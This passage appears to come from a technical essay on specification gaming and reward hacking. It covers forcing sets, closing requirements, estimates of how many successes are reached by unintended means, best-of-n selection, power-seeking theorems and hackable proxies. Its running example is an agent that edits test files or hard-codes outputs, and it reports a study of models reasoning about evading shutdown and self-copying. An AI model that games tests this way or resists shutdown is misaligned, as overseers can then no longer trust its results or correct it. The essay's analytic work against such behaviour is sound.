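How many clues an arrangement needs depends on how many alternatives are open. Suppose a manager has to assign ten people to ten jobs. If everyone can do every job, the manager has to state nine of the assignments before the last one follows. But if the people come in five pairs, and each pair is qualified only for the same two jobs, five statements are enough, one for each pair. Liu and colleagues prove a general bound:

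F ≤ n − n²/e

F is the largest forcing number of any perfect matching in the graph, n is the number of edges in a perfect matching, and e is the number of edges in the whole graph. When everyone can do every job, e is 100 and the bound is 10 − 100/100 = 9. With the five pairs, e is 20 and the bound is 10 − 100/20 = 5. The bound is exact in both cases. The formula doesn't apply to written specifications, but in practice, taking options away from an agent can similarly reduce the number of things its instructions have to specify.

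Some solutions to a puzzle can take more clues to determine than other solutions to the same puzzle. *Bounds on the Complete Forcing Numbers of Graphs* (2024) gives a graph with eight vertices in which a single edge forces one matching, but forcing another takes two edges.

*Some tight bounds on the minimum and maximum forcing numbers of graphs* (2021) gives a condition for a set of clues to be forcing. If the edges of a closed loop are alternately in a perfect matching and outside it, swapping the two kinds of edge along the loop produces a different perfect matching. A set of clues is forcing exactly when it contains at least one edge from every such loop, because that edge blocks the swap. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete even for quite sparse graphs, according to *Maximizing the Minimum and Maximum Forcing Numbers of Perfect Matchings of Graphs* (2020). As with the exact deletion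 test, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### Closing requirements

Whoever sets an objective seldom needs to specify a single plan, only to rule out the unintended ones. For example, two programmers will repair the same bug differently, and the person who set the objective may be happy with either repair. Closing requirements are added requirements that together exclude every unintended plan that meets the objective and leave at least one intended plan that meets it.

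*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) traces such requirements to the parts of a user's intent that the prompt leaves out: unstated requirements, assumed constraints, and alternatives the user rejected without writing them down. Each unintended plan that a reviewer finds points to such an omission.

Adding the missing requirement to the prompt is not enough, because a run that ignores it still makes all the tests pass. The developer has to enforce the requirement. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of repair: revising what the agent is rewarded for, and changing the environment to enforce constraints left implicit. To protect the test files, a developer can fail every run that alters them or make them read-only.

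Choosing the requirements is a covering problem. Let B be the set of unintended plans that meet the objective, and let c(r) be the cost of imposing requirement r. For each candidate, set x(r) to 1 if the developer adopts it and to 0 otherwise. The cheapest closing set minimises the sum of c(r)·x(r), subject to two conditions:

- For each plan b in B, the developer adopts at least one requirement that excludes b.
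- At least one intended plan violates none of the adopted requirements.

Without the condition about intended plans, this is the hitting set problem, which requires picking at least one item from each of several lists. Each list here contains the requirements that would exclude one unintended plan. In *Strengthening Landmark Heuristics via Hitting Sets*, Bonet and Helmert describe hitting set as one of the first problems proved NP-complete.

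The usual shortcut is a greedy method, which Haslum and colleagues use for landmarks and credit to a 1979 paper by Chvátal. It needs one extra step to keep an intended plan alive:

1. Choose an intended plan to protect, and discard every candidate requirement that would exclude it.
2. For each remaining candidate, count the unintended plans it would exclude that are still open, and divide its cost by that number.
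3. Adopt the candidate with the lowest cost per excluded plan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unintended plan is open. If one stays open and no candidate excludes it, the list of candidates is too short, or the developer should protect a different plan.

The running example has two unintended plans to exclude. The costs in the table are invented and stand for hours of the developer's work.

| Candidate requirement | Cost | Excludes editing the tests? | Excludes hard-coding? | Excludes the proper fix? |
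|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files unchanged | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| No hard-coded outputs | 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden tests also pass | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program unchanged | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

If the developer has thought only of "test files unchanged" and "no hard-coded outputs", both are necessary, because dropping either one allows the plan it excludes. With both in place, the proper fix is the only plan in the example that still meets the objective.

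With all four candidates, the greedy method first discards "program unchanged" because it would exclude the proper fix. Per excluded plan, "test files unchanged" takes 2 hours, banning hard-coded outputs takes 8, and adding hidden tests takes 4.5, so the method adopts "test files unchanged". Hard-coding is then the only unintended plan left. The ban would exclude it in 8 hours and hidden tests in 9, so the method adopts the ban, for a total of 10 hours. Hidden tests alone would have excluded both unintended plans in 9 hours, so the greedy method doesn't find the set that takes the least time.

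The greedy answer can't be very far off, however. If no single requirement excludes more than d unintended plans, it costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as much as the best answer, which is 1.5 times in this example. For a short list, the developer can also compute an exact answer. Bonet and Helmert give a method whose running time grows roughly as k·4^k, where k is the number of lists to hit. Ten unintended plans would take around ten million elementary steps, which is trivial for a computer. If the plans fall into groups such that no requirement affects more than one group, the developer can solve each group separately, which is faster still.

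The step that protects an intended plan is easy to forget, and adding rules without it can be worse than adding none. The quickest way to exclude both unintended plans is to forbid changes to the test files and to the program, which takes 3 hours in total, but then no plan makes the tests pass. If the developer forbids changes to the program alone, editing the tests becomes the only way to succeed. That one action is then a forcing set, and an objective that allowed cheating now requires it. A developer should therefore repeat the deletion test after adding any requirement.

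If a test contradicts the specification, the method stops at its first step because there is no intended plan to protect. No set of closing requirements exists until someone corrects the test.

Protecting only one intended plan is also a low standard. A rule that the repair must match a reference solution line by line would meet this standard, because it allows one intended plan, but it would reject every other good repair. It is better to protect a varied sample of acceptable plans and discard any requirement that excludes many of them.

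### The list of actions matters

The deletion test and the covering problem both start from a list of actions, and different lists can give different results. Suppose the only action on the list is "edit files". Every success requires it, so it is a forcing set. But it covers the proper fix, the edited tests and the hard-coded outputs, so the author can neither accept nor reject it. Splitting it into "edit the program" and "edit the tests" separates out the plan of editing the tests, but still groups hard-coding with the proper fix, as in the causal diagram of the same task.

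Dividing the listed actions into smaller ones does not always help. No single keystroke is objectionable. Sometimes the author rejects a combination of actions, as when Claude Opus 4.5 cancelled and rebooked a flight, though each step was permitted. A test that deletes single actions could exclude that combination only by deleting legitimate actions.

Mannucci and Sambin's relations apply to any property of a run, so a reviewer can add properties such as "cancelled a booking and replaced it with a different one" or "gives correct answers only on tested inputs" and check whether every successful run has at least one of the rejected properties. This makes the analysis more precise, but the reviewer has to think of the right properties, and the fast methods for planning tasks no longer apply directly.

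### Cost and likelihood

A set of actions is either forcing or not. The unintended actions in the running example are not a forcing set, because the agent produces the proper fix with probability 0.04. They would still not be a forcing set if that probability were one in a million, although nearly every success would then be unintended.

The verdict is more informative when it accounts for a budget. Let b* be the smallest budget, in time, money or steps, that is enough to meet the objective without unintended actions. Under any smaller budget, the objective can't be met without them, so the unintended actions form a forcing set. If hard-coding takes a minute and a real repair takes an afternoon, an agent with a thirty-minute limit is in a forced environment, even if every test is correct. Developers can create forced environments just by shortening a time limit. Reporting b* next to the agent's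 budget shows how close the objective is to forcing unintended actions.

Mannucci and Sambin also propose budgets, but theirs limit which properties of a run an evaluator can verify. With a larger budget, the evaluator can find both more successes and more violations, so a verdict that held under a small budget may fail under a larger one.

Action costs also show how much protection a forced objective offers against cheating. Helmert and Domshlak use the lowest action cost in a forcing set as a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If an objective can be met only by editing the tests or hard-coding the outputs, making the test files very hard to alter achieves little while hard-coding remains easy.

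Several forcing sets together can give a better lower bound on a plan's cost than any one of them. Bonet and Helmert give an example with three conditions to satisfy and three actions, each of which costs 1 and satisfies two of the conditions. Each condition can be satisfied by only two of the actions, so any two actions form a forcing set. One forcing set alone shows only that a plan costs at least 1. But no single action belongs to all three sets, so every plan needs at least two actions and costs at least 2.

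### Actions that nobody listed

The most serious limitation is that the list may be incomplete. *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post on avoiding side effects, observes that nobody can list all the bad things an agent could do. An omission affects some verdicts more than others.

| Verdict | What an unlisted action can do to it |
|---|---|
| The objective does not force unintended means, because a clean plan succeeds | Nothing, since the clean plan still succeeds |
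| The objective forces unintended means | Overturn it, but only by opening a route that the author accepts |
| The added requirements close the objective | Overturn it by opening any new unintended route |

A claim that an objective is closed is thus the easiest to overturn, and also the one a developer most wants to make. The claim is reliable where the developer built the whole environment and knows every route. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses such an environment, a small simulated world with a known gap between the reward and the designer's intent, so it can measure exactly how a countermeasure affects that gap. The claim is less reliable for an agent with a command line and a network connection, which has far more routes than anyone can write down.

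For the same reason, Mannucci and Sambin argue that engineers should not define safety as the absence of listed violations. They prefer to define the set of properties a run may have, and to count a run as safe only if everything observed about it falls within that set. An unlisted trick then fails by default, as long as it leaves some trace in what the evaluator observes. A developer who relies on a list of prohibitions can still use closing requirements, but should state the claim as "closed against these routes", attach the dated list, and review the claim whenever the agent gains a new tool.

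## Estimating the chance that a success was reached by unintended means

Even when an agent can meet an objective by acceptable means, it may seldom do so. The unintended share measures how serious this is. It is the probability that a plan used unintended means, given that it met the objective:

unintended share = P(unintended success) / P(success)

Both probabilities come from the reference distribution. In the running example, the proper fix has probability 0.04, editing the tests 0.01 and hard-coding 0.03. The agent therefore succeeds with probability 0.08. Unintended plans account for 0.04 of that, so their share is 0.04/0.08 = 0.50. A developer who knows only that all the tests pass should put the chance that the agent made a proper fix at 50%.

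The next table shows how the share changes when the developer adds the requirements discussed in the last section.

| Requirement added | Intended successes | Unintended successes | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Test files unchanged | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| No hard-coded outputs | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The ban on hard-coding removes three quarters of the unintended successes, which lowers the chance that a success was unintended from 0.50 to 0.01/0.05 = 0.20. Multiplying 0.50 by a quarter gives 0.125, which is too low because the ban also reduces the total number of successes. Each new requirement changes both the numerator and the denominator, so the developer has to recalculate both.

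The greedy method first adopted "test files unchanged", which is easier to add, but it counts each unintended plan once, no matter how often the agent follows it. A developer who has time for only one of the two requirements may prefer the ban on hard-coding, since hard-coding is three times as common as editing the tests.

These figures assume that a blocked attempt fails. If the agent instead hard-coded the outputs every time it found the test files read-only, the share would stay at 0.50. The calculation is therefore a forecast, and the developer should check it by running the agent again under the new rules.

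Faulty tests raise the unintended share. With a forced share of 0.10, only the unintended plans can pass in a tenth of the repositories, so the agent's overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.076. The chance of an unintended success is still 0.04, so the unintended share is 0.04/0.076, or about 0.53. Averaging the shares for the two kinds of repository (0.50 and 1), weighted by how common each kind is, would give 0.55. This is slightly too high because the agent succeeds less often in the forced repositories.

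### Choosing the reference distribution

The same objective can have a different unintended share under each reference distribution. A developer can deal with this by stating where the plans came from, just as doctors state which population they mean when they give the chance that a positive test result is right. That chance depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The table compares three sources of plans. Its figures for the untuned model (the model before any training on the task) are invented.

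| Source of plans | Intended successes | Unintended successes | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five listed plans, all equally likely | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Samples from an untuned model | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| Samples from the agent to be deployed | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Treating all plans as equally likely requires no agent, so a developer can do it while still drafting the objective. It works best in a small simulated world where someone can list every plan. But the answer depends on how the list divides the plans. If the developer splits hard-coding into "use a lookup table" and "use a chain of if-statements", three of the four successful plans are unintended and the share rises from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the task is the same. Equal weighting is useful for comparing two specifications against the same list, but it is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

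Samples from an untuned model help predict what training might reinforce. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can concentrate probability on solutions the model could already produce. Training may therefore make an exploit common even if it appeared only occasionally beforehand. In the table, training has made intended successes about seven times as common and unintended ones twenty times as common. The share of successes reached by unintended means has doubled, which a developer who saw only the higher pass rate would miss.

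To judge whether to trust a reported success, the developer needs samples from the agent that produced it, with the same prompt, tools and time limit. This distribution matters most for deployment decisions, and it also goes out of date fastest. A new model, a new tool or a change to the prompt can alter the share of successes reached by unintended means, so the developer should report the exact version of the agent with each estimate.

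If a requirement blocks an unintended plan and the blocked attempts fail, the share of successes reached by unintended means can't rise, whichever distribution the developer uses. How much it falls depends on how often the agent would have followed that plan.

### What happens when the developer keeps the best of several attempts

Developers often run an agent several times and keep one result. In best-of-n sampling, they take n independent attempts, score each one and keep the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. If the score is pass or fail, they keep a passing attempt whenever there is one.

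In the running example, a single attempt fails with probability 0.92, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.57. Passing plans all get the same score, so half of the results the developer keeps are still unintended. The chance of ending up with an unintended success rises from 0.04 to 0.28, and so does the chance of ending up with a proper fix.

The share of successes reached by unintended means therefore limits what repeated attempts can achieve. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that resampling until the tests pass doesn't make a passing program any more likely to be correct, so no amount of computing can raise accuracy above a certain limit. On HumanEval and MBPP, two coding benchmarks with limited tests, they found that a model's rate of false passes (incorrect programs that pass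 the tests) was closely related to its accuracy on a single attempt. They conclude that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one just by trying more often.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted a false pass as a loss. Extra attempts can do harm when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt at an easy bug produces a proper fix with probability 0.5 and an unintended success with probability 0.05. For a hard bug, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.05. If the agent makes one attempt at each bug in a large set, half easy and half hard, about 17% of the successes are unintended. With up to ten attempts at each bug, stopping at the first success, about 35% are. The unintended share for each kind of bug doesn't change, but the first attempt already succeeds on most of the easy bugs, so further attempts increase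 the proportion of successes that come from hard bugs, where nearly every success is unintended.

Repeated sampling also makes rare outcomes a concern. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem in some experiments, and warns that unit tests' false passes and false fails matter at this scale. If the developer then trains a model on the attempts that passed, and the unintended share is 0.50, half of the training examples demonstrate unintended means.

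### Measuring how much selection has taken place

The KL divergence measures how much selection has changed the probability distribution over plans. If p(x) is the probability of plan x before selection and q(x) is its probability afterwards, the divergence is the sum of q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x)) over all plans. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing.

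For best-of-n sampling, researchers commonly use the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the ranks of the attempts alone. Let u be the fraction of all possible attempts that score below a given one. Before selection, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After selection, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 attempts must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) after selection, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for ten attempts and 3.62 for a hundred.

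The derivation assumes that no two attempts tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives either a good or a bad answer with equal probability. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as the number of attempts increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the n attempts.

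Pass-or-fail selection in the running example is far from meeting that condition. With ten attempts, the true divergence is 0.78 nats, just over half the formula's value. However many attempts are made, the divergence cannot exceed −log 0.08, or 2.53 nats, the value reached when a developer keeps sampling until an attempt passes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also lists the standard formula as an upper bound, and adds a bound for a softer method that favours high scores without always taking the highest.

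Best-of-n applies only mild optimization pressure, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), OpenAI calculated that reaching a divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 attempts, and said that developers typically use reinforcement learning to reach divergences that large.

The same post described a way to estimate the effect of best-of-n without running the agent n times for every result. It reuses one batch of attempts:

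1. Run the agent N times, where N is at least n, and rank the attempts from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest).
2. Consider every possible group of n attempts from the batch. The attempt with rank i is the best in C(i − 1, n − 1) of these groups, because its companions must all come from the i − 1 attempts below it. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.
3. Divide that number by C(N, n), the total number of groups, to get the attempt's weight.
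4. Multiply each attempt's true value by its weight, and add up the results.

The method can also estimate the share of successes that were unintended. The developer divides the total weight of the unintended successes by the total weight of all successes. With four attempts and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, from the lowest-scoring attempt to the highest. Suppose the highest-scoring attempt hard-coded the outputs, the next was a proper fix and the other two failed. The estimated share under best-of-2 is then (3/6)/(5/6) = 0.60, compared with 0.50 in the batch itself.

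The same batch can be used for several values of n, but the estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches N. At n = N, it depends entirely on the single highest-scoring attempt.

### Graded scores can change the share

Selecting attempts by pass or fail doesn't change the share of successes reached by unintended means on any one task, because all passing attempts get the same score. A graded score can favour either intended or unintended plans. For example, extra points for fast code may favour hard-coded outputs, which need no calculation and so may run faster than a proper fix. Points for passing hidden tests would favour the proper fix.

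The table gives the share in the running example under three scores, all of which rank every passing plan above every failing one. The calculation uses the general rule that Beirami and colleagues state for best-of-n. Under this rule, the chance of selecting a plan is the probability of scoring no higher than that plan, raised to the power n, minus the probability of scoring strictly lower, also raised to the power n.

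| Attempts | Pass or fail only | Unintended plans score higher | Proper fix scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When unintended plans score higher, the chance of keeping a proper fix is about 0.017 after a hundred attempts, less than half the chance after one, so selecting from more attempts has made the developer worse off. Reward-model overoptimisation curves show this kind of decline for learned scores.

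The number of attempts and the KL divergence measure how strongly the developer has selected, but not which kind of success the selection favors. A developer who plans to use a graded score should therefore check how it ranks intended and unintended successes. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an advantage of one point has the same effect as an advantage of a thousand.

### Comparing the cheapest routes

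The unintended share depends on what the agent currently does. It is useful to report it alongside the effort ratio, which is the least effort needed to meet the objective by an unintended plan divided by the least effort needed by an intended one. If hard-coding takes two minutes and a proper fix takes forty, the ratio is 0.05. A ratio below 1 means the unintended route takes less effort. If every plan takes some effort, the ratio is 0 when no intended plan exists and infinite when no unintended plan does.

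The ratio must compare how much each plan uses of a resource that actually constrains the agent, such as time or computing. A low ratio with a low unintended share suggests that an exploit needing relatively little of that resource exists but the agent rarely uses it, perhaps because it hasn't found it. This should worry a developer who plans to train the agent further or to penalise long runs. If the share is high even though the unintended plan needs more of the resource, the cause may be a habit from training, and slightly increasing the amount the exploit needs may not help.

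The effort needed to carry out a plan doesn't measure how hard the plan is to discover, which matters for exploits as obscure as the yellow mold in NetHack. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many plans of each kind exist, so one low-effort exploit among thousands of good repairs gives the same ratio as a thousand such exploits.

### When the sample contains no unintended successes

Suppose a developer examines 100 successes and finds that none used unintended means. The true share of unintended successes may still be above zero. If that share is p, the chance of seeing none among n independent successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because −log 0.05 is about 3. This is called the rule of three, and it gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after zero events in n samples. For the developer's 100 successes, the limit is about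 3%.

For the unintended share, n counts only successful runs. The agent in the running example succeeds in 8% of attempts. A hundred runs would produce about eight successes, and even if all eight were clean, the share could be as high as 0.31. (The rule of three gives 0.38, but it is accurate only for larger samples.) To show that the share is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 clean successes, which would take around 3,750 runs.

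Small samples are just as uninformative when they contain unintended successes. If four of eight successes are unintended, the estimate is 0.50, but a 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.84.

The rule assumes that the samples are independent and that the judge recognises every unintended success. Three hundred runs on one bug provide little evidence about other bugs. A low limit can still allow many incidents. If 1% of successes are reached by unintended means, an agent that reports 10,000 successes will have reached about 100 of them that way.

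### The share of objectives that favour an action

The unintended share depends on which plans the agent follows for a single objective. Researchers can also start with a single action, such as avoiding shutdown, and ask how many objectives it would serve. An action that is useful for most objectives could become an unintended means under many different specifications.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an action's optimality probability. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on its current state. The optimality probability of action a in state s is the chance that, for a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, at least one optimal policy takes a in s.

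The answer again depends on the distribution. If every reward function in it rewards only being shut down, shutdown is optimal with probability 1. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take any distribution over reward functions and consider every rearrangement of the rewards among the states. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting distribution, it is more likely than the other to be optimal in at least as many rearrangements as it is less likely.

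*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from Pac-Man, where the player can die at once to a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible arrangements. Death is worth the most in two of them and a fruit is worth the most in the other four, so survival is optimal in two thirds.

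Turner and colleagues prove two main results about such choices:

- **Keeping options open.** Suppose that the possible futures after action a include a copy of all the futures after action b, with the states relabelled. If the agent can reach these futures only by choosing a or b now, then a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions.
- **Ending up in larger sets of final states.** If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, most reward functions favour larger sets of states or cycles in which it can remain. It therefore tends not to end up in any one particular state where it would stay forever. Shutdown is often such a state.

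They also define a state's power as the agent's ability to collect future reward from that state, averaged across many reward functions. For example, suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to another state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

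These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that favours set A has n distinct rearrangements that favour set B, with no overlap, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. For the first move in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where A contains one action and B contains four, a procedure that picks the most rewarded action has n = 4, so at least four fifths of the settings that favour one set over the other favour B. A procedure that chooses at random also meets the condition, but one that always takes the same action does not.

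### Do random goals favour power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow approaches the question through decision theory, imagining a rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. Every outcome has the same expected value to the agent, deviations above and below that value are equally likely, and how much the agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values the others. Given any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. When the agent can also care about which action it takes, each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, or at least 25% for three options.

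The apparent conflict with the power-seeking theorems comes from how the options are arranged. Suppose an agent can take prize A today or wait and choose later from B, C, D and E. For any two prizes, it is equally likely to prefer either one. But if each of the five prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, A is the favourite with probability 0.2, so the agent waits with probability 0.8. Gallow accepts that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later.

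Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking survival or power. For example, suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, because only playing leads to later choices. An agent that picks among complete plans and sticks to its pick would probably play, risking its life for more options.

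Gallow also finds that random desires favour actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, actions that preserve the agent's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the idea that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it need not be failing to pursue any goal it has.

The assumption that desires for different outcomes are independent is open to doubt, because an agent that values one outcome will often value similar ones. When critics objected to the distribution in an online discussion of the draft, Gallow asked which one they would use instead. Anyone who says that "most" goals favour power also has to say which distribution they are using.

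Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers it with weaker assumptions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no set of goals in advance, and give zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, but desires need not be independent. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) an agent can bring about, and proves a result for each of four definitions.

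| Position X gives more power than position Y if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Is more likely to choose X |
| X extends the range of lotteries beyond Y's in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers and more, after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends the range beyond Y's in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |

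Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first position, because eliminating the worthless outcome gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that finds only one outcome worthwhile prefers the second, because it can get that outcome with probability 3/5 instead of 1/2. Which position is more likely to be chosen therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

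Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but concludes that it may predict little in a world where every option closes off others. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty.

### From counting objectives to predicting behaviour

The power-seeking theorems give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify good reward functions.

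Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this weakness prevents the theorems from supporting predictions of catastrophe. One of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless, if agents would actually go there. But if a sophisticated agent would regard these states as much the same as shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. The uniform distribution over plans had the same flaw, since splitting hard-coding into two plans changed the share.

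Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Someone who would rather help an old woman than rob her isn't close to becoming a criminal just because there are many possible crimes. Another objection is that the claim that an agent would disempower humanity is much stronger than the claim that it would avoid shutdown, and needs its own argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether agents must have a single overriding goal, since evolved agents such as humans don't have one.

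These objections do not show that the mathematics is wrong, but they are convincing reasons not to use the counts as forecasts. The Dreamland problem affects Tarsney's first two results less because they compare ranges of lotteries without relabelling any outcomes. Their weakness is that real choices seldom satisfy the definitions they use.

Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of training, on a benchmark of 76 tasks. Another model judged whether each response contained reasoning associated with goals such as evading shutdown, self-copying or deception. With further optimisation, the rate of such reasoning rose from 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning began to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final model.

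The study covers one family of models and measures what they wrote rather than what they would do. A second judge agreed with the first on about 69% of the responses on average, and on 55% at the peak, so the peak rate is uncertain. The fall in the rate from the first version to the last is better supported, since the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses. The rate changed almost fourfold between the peak and the end of training, so an estimate from an earlier version of an agent may not hold for a later one.

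A developer can avoid the problem of random objectives by counting only the tasks the agent will actually receive. Suppose there are twenty, and disabling the time limit would raise the agent's score on eighteen of them. Preventing the agent from changing the time limit would then protect eighteen specifications.

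## Comparing two proxies for the same goal

Developers who can't measure the intended goal directly usually have more than one proxy to choose from, such as two test suites, or a test suite and a learned score. How a proxy ranks policies matters more than the size of its values, because training and selection move an agent towards policies with a higher proxy return, the total reward a policy earns on average under the proxy. This does no harm as long as no move lowers the true return, the total the policy would earn under a reward that measured the intended goal exactly.

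### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this condition into a definition. Let J₁(π) be the true return of a policy π and J₂(π) its proxy return. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no two policies in the set satisfy both inequalities, the rewards are unhackable. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies:

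| | First policy | Second policy | Third policy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Proxy A | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Proxy B | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

Proxy A gives the second and third policies the same return, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Under proxy B, switching from the third policy to the second raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and cuts the true return from 2 to 1.

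Two kinds of proxy are always unhackable. One, which Skalse and colleagues call equivalent, ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The other, a trivial proxy, gives every policy the same return, so the agent has nothing to aim for. Proxy A is a simplification, which is neither equivalent nor trivial. It turns some of the true reward's strict preferences into ties, keeps existing ties and reverses no preferences.

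An attempt to simplify a reward can easily produce a hackable proxy. In an example from the same paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that awards one point per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores two points and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores one point and is worth 3. Leaving a room out of the reward can also make the proxy hackable.

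### What random choice does to the definition

Proxy A is unhackable if the agent must follow exactly one of the three policies. Suppose instead that it picks at random before it starts, following the first policy 40% of the time and the third 60% of the time. This mixture has a true return of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and a proxy return of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Switching from the mixture to the second policy, which has a true and proxy return of 1, raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the true return from 1.2 to 1. Proxy A is therefore hackable if the agent can mix policies this way.

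A mixture needs 50% of the third policy to match the second policy's true return, and 100% to match the second policy's proxy return. Every mixture in between, including the 60% one, has a higher true return than the second policy and a lower proxy return.

The same reasoning rules out almost every proxy. Suppose a proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial. They then share a best policy and a worst policy. Mixtures of these two policies cover every return from the lowest to the highest, so for any other policy, one mixture matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. This cannot happen if the rewards are unhackable, so each policy's two mixtures must be the same, and the proxy therefore orders all policies exactly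 as the true reward does.

This argument requires an agent that can remember its initial random choice. Skalse and colleagues prove a version for agents that choose each action based only on the current situation. If a set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy reachable by a small enough change to its action probabilities, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set are also equivalent on it. The result also holds for the set of policies close to the best and for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each situation, because both sets contain small variations in every direction.

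A finite list of policies is less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues state that such a list always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its opposite until the first strict preference between policies becomes a tie. The reward at that point has lost a distinction but has not reversed any preference.

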